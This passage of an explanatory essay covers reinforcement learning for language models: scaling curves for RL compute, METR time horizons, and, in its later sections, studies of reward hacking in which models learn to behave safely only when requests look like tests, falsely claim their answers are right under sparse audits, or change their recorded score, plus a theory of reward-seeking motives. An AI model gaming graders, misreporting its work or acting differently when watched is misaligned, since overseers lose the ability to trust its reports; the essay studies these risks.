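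I think this is a good reply to the claim that learning from experience must be slow. It is less helpful for a model solving a maths problem on its own, because the model wrote the whole attempt and the grade is the only new information. The one-bit limit applies to algorithms that learn only from the grade, including the usual form of RLVR.

### Scores that follow a curve

If grades are so uninformative, we might expect erratic progress. But Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that some training runs follow a simple curve closely enough to predict their later scores. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor). The curve is

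R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B),

where R is the score after compute C, R₀ the starting score and A the ceiling. M is the compute that delivers half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises.

Suppose a model starts at 30%, its ceiling is 61% and B is 2. With compute M, it scores 45.5%. Doubling the compute brings it to 54.8%, doubling again to 59.2%, and a third doubling to 60.5%. The third doubling uses four times as much additional compute as the first and adds about a seventh as many points.

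Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the scores up to 100,000. For a larger model, a curve fitted up to 16,000 GPU-hours stayed accurate up to 45,000. The scores came from 1,000 mathematics problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. The researchers left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run because including them made the fits less stable. Some other training recipes became unstable before a curve could be useful.

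In a comparison of reinforcement learning recipes, the best one had a fitted ceiling of 61%, plus or minus about 2 points between runs. This isn't a limit on outcome reward itself, because changes clearly unrelated to what a model can learn from outcome reward can raise the ceiling. In one test, computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%. Longer answers and larger batches of attempts also raised the ceiling. A larger model surpassed a smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Many other choices mostly changed how fast a model approached its ceiling.

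A prediction that is right about scores on held-out problems can still be wrong about wider ability. These problems come from the same collection as the training problems, so they test only the least demanding kind of generality. In runs with small batches, scores on the held-out problems kept improving while scores on other tests stagnated.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tried similar predictions on a wider range of tasks. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and another on mathematics and programming, then fitted curves to the first 200 steps and tested the predictions up to step 350. The predictions were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all tests, but much less so for programming, planning and individual tests.

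They also compared the levelling curve with a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Over the first 200 steps, the two often looked almost the same. Later, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run began to level off. A developer with only the early part of a run can therefore fit the data very well and still not know whether a ceiling is near.

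### Why the average is smoother than its parts

Differences in how quickly rare steps spread may explain why average scores rise smoothly. Suppose 1,000 problems each need one rare step, which raises the chance of success by 40 percentage points, and the steps' starting probabilities are distributed evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 0.0001. By the formula for rare steps, the most common steps reach a probability of 50% after about 33 units of training and the rarest after about 25,000. Each tenfold increase in training then makes the needed step common on roughly another third of the problems, so the average score rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. The score on any single problem still stays flat and then jumps, as described earlier.

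The average score alone is enough to predict how many more problems the model will solve by next month. Predicting which problems would require knowing how likely the model was at the start to take each useful step, including steps nobody has thought of. The average score would also look the same if some of the steps were tricks that fooled the grader.

Real models change more than their averages suggest. Cheng and colleagues had a language model sort solutions to 240 questions by the strategy they used. Equal-sized samples of solutions to the same question contained an average of 3.24 strategies before training and 2.66 after. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 attempts at the question. Many of these strategies probably weren't new, because a strategy the base model used 5% of the time would be missing from all 16 attempts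 about 44% of the time.

The effects outside mathematics were even harder to predict. On many other tasks, the performance of a Gemma model trained on the same problems moved in the opposite direction from the Qwen model's. To explain this, Cheng and colleagues propose that training shifts probability between strategies the model already has. Learning to prefer a strategy on one task makes the model prefer it on tasks that look similar, and this helps only if the strategy also works there.

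Shen and colleagues saw a related mix of effects in chess. On easy puzzles, reward mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, but also strengthened wrong ones. Average accuracy on one attempt was rising throughout.

### What the public record can show

The best-known measure of progress outside the laboratories is the *time horizon* published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR reported time horizons of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for its later Claude Opus 4.5. METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019.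 A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current test set has too few hard tasks. So we know that horizons grew quickly up to that point, but not whether the growth has since sped up or slowed down.

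Longer horizons are also compatible with several accounts of what training does, including Wang and colleagues' argument that improving single steps is enough. If each step succeeds independently with probability 0.99, a model has an even chance of finishing 69 steps. At 0.995, it has an even chance of finishing 138, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

Developers disclose some facts about their reinforcement learning, but rarely the ones needed here. Khatri and colleagues report that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Cheng and colleagues note that Meta reported training scores for Muse Spark, released in April 2026, that rose with the logarithm of the number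 of reinforcement learning steps.

These figures describe how much training took place or how scores rose during it. They don't show how much of a newer model's ability came from that training. Successive models usually differ in pretraining, reinforcement learning, tools and the amount of inference they use, and public data can't separate these contributions.

Even with complete data, there might be no single answer to how much of a model's improvement came from reinforcement learning. For example, reinforcement learning alone might add 2 points to a model's score and a longer answer limit alone might add 1, while the two together add 15 because training taught the model to use the extra room. No division of the remaining 12 points between them would satisfy everyone. To measure the effect of reinforcement learning under given conditions, a developer would have to test the same model before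 and after it, with the same tools and answer limit.

### Exploits earn reward too

A rising score may also come partly from exploits, like the boat that circled for points. The policy gradient reinforces an exploit, like any other step, according to how much it raises the reward, so exploits are more of a problem on hard tasks. Suppose a trick passes the grader 90% of the time. If the model can solve the task honestly 60% of the time, the trick raises its success rate by 30 percentage points, but if it can solve the task only 5% of the time, the trick raises it by 85. Developers who move to harder tasks to keep a model learning therefore also increase the reward for cheating, unless their graders improve as well.

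*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) tested whether language models find such exploits without being told to look for them. The researchers built four training environments, each with a different loophole. In the first, a model could learn to behave safely only when a request looked like a test. In the second, it reported whether its own answers were correct and was occasionally audited. The third scored summaries by how many words and phrases they shared with a reference text, and in the fourth, the model could change its recorded score.

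The models often learned to use the loopholes. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes two ways this happened. With the self-reports and the test-like requests, models found the exploit by chance, earned a reward and then used it more and more. With the summaries, copying phrases earned a reward from the start, so models didn't have to find the exploit by chance first.

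Occasional audits may not be enough to train a model to admit its mistakes. Suppose a model receives a reward of 1 for claiming that its answer is right, 0 for admitting a mistake, and −2 when an audit catches a false claim. If audits cover a tenth of answers, a false claim has an average reward of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so training favours it. Admitting the mistake has a higher average reward only when audits cover more than a third of answers.

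Ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved as the exploits spread, so a developer watching only the usual scores could have missed the exploits. Student models also picked up exploits by imitating a model that had learned them. In several cases, exploits learned through reward were harder to remove than those learned by imitation.

It is less clear whether the exploits carry over to other tasks. IBM Research describes them as broadly generalisable skills that can help a model find further exploits. The paper's abstract says only that they transfer in "structured but limited ways", which seems the safer description. The researchers also deliberately made these environments vulnerable, so the results don't show how often exploits arise in a laboratory's normal training.

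Some models do attend to the grader outside such experiments. In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI agents that had misbehaved during an evaluation seemed motivated mainly by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### Which motives could this training favour?

An agent that uses one loophole might have learned a narrow habit, or it might have learned to look for whatever the grader rewards. The *behavioural selection model* is a theory about which of these to expect. *Physics of RL*, a post on the emergence of reward-seeking, summarises it as the claim that patterns of thinking correlated with high reward become more common during reinforcement learning. This is the formula for a single step, applied to a motive instead.

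Several motives could fit the same training record. An agent might want to do the task well, or want reward for its own sake. It might want something else and seek reward as a means to that end, for example to avoid changes to its goals. Or it might have habits that earn reward without thinking about reward at all. If these agents all earned the same amount, selection on reward wouldn't distinguish between them, and the outcome would depend on which pattern was more common initially and which was easier to learn.

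*Physics of RL* turns part of this into a toy mathematical model in which every attempt either includes reasoning about how to earn reward or relies on skills specific to the task. Both approaches improve with use and can eventually reach the same score. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win because it works better at first. It can also win from an equal start if the agent gets better at it faster.

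With many environments, the growth of each approach also depends on how well it transfers between them. Suppose learning to reason about reward in one environment has a tenth as much effect in each of the others, while learning a task-specific skill has only a hundredth as much. Training on 100 environments then reinforces reward-seeking about 10.9 times as much as training on one, and the specific skill about 2.0 times as much. In the toy model, greater variety can therefore make reward-seeking dominant even when it starts out very rare.

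The post calls the result a scaling law. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the boundary between the two outcomes is close to a straight line. So each time reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, the number of environments it needs to win grows by a roughly constant factor.

This theoretical argument rests on strong assumptions. Reward-seeking has to give an initial advantage on average and carry over at least as well as task-specific skills. The model also assumes that ordinary improvement at a task doesn't help the reward-seeking approach at all, which the post's author considers unrealistic, and it leaves out the effort of thinking about reward. One commenter argued that if reward-seeking only added to skills the agent needed anyway, training might just improve those skills.

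Variety in training also favours general habits other than reward-seeking. Another commenter gave arithmetic as an example of a skill that carries over widely, and the previous section's argument for variety applies equally to checking one's work. The toy model compares reward-seeking only with narrow skills, so it doesn't show that reward-seeking would beat a general habit of solving problems honestly. Which habit wins probably depends on how many loopholes the graders leave. When there are few, thinking about the grader adds little reward beyond what careful work would get anyway.

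The post proposes testing the theory on small language models in which researchers can set the starting frequency of reward-seeking and its initial advantage. They would train the models on different numbers of environments and measure how far each approach carries over to environments not used in training. If training on more environments didn't let reward-seeking take over from a lower starting frequency, the scaling law would be wrong for those models.
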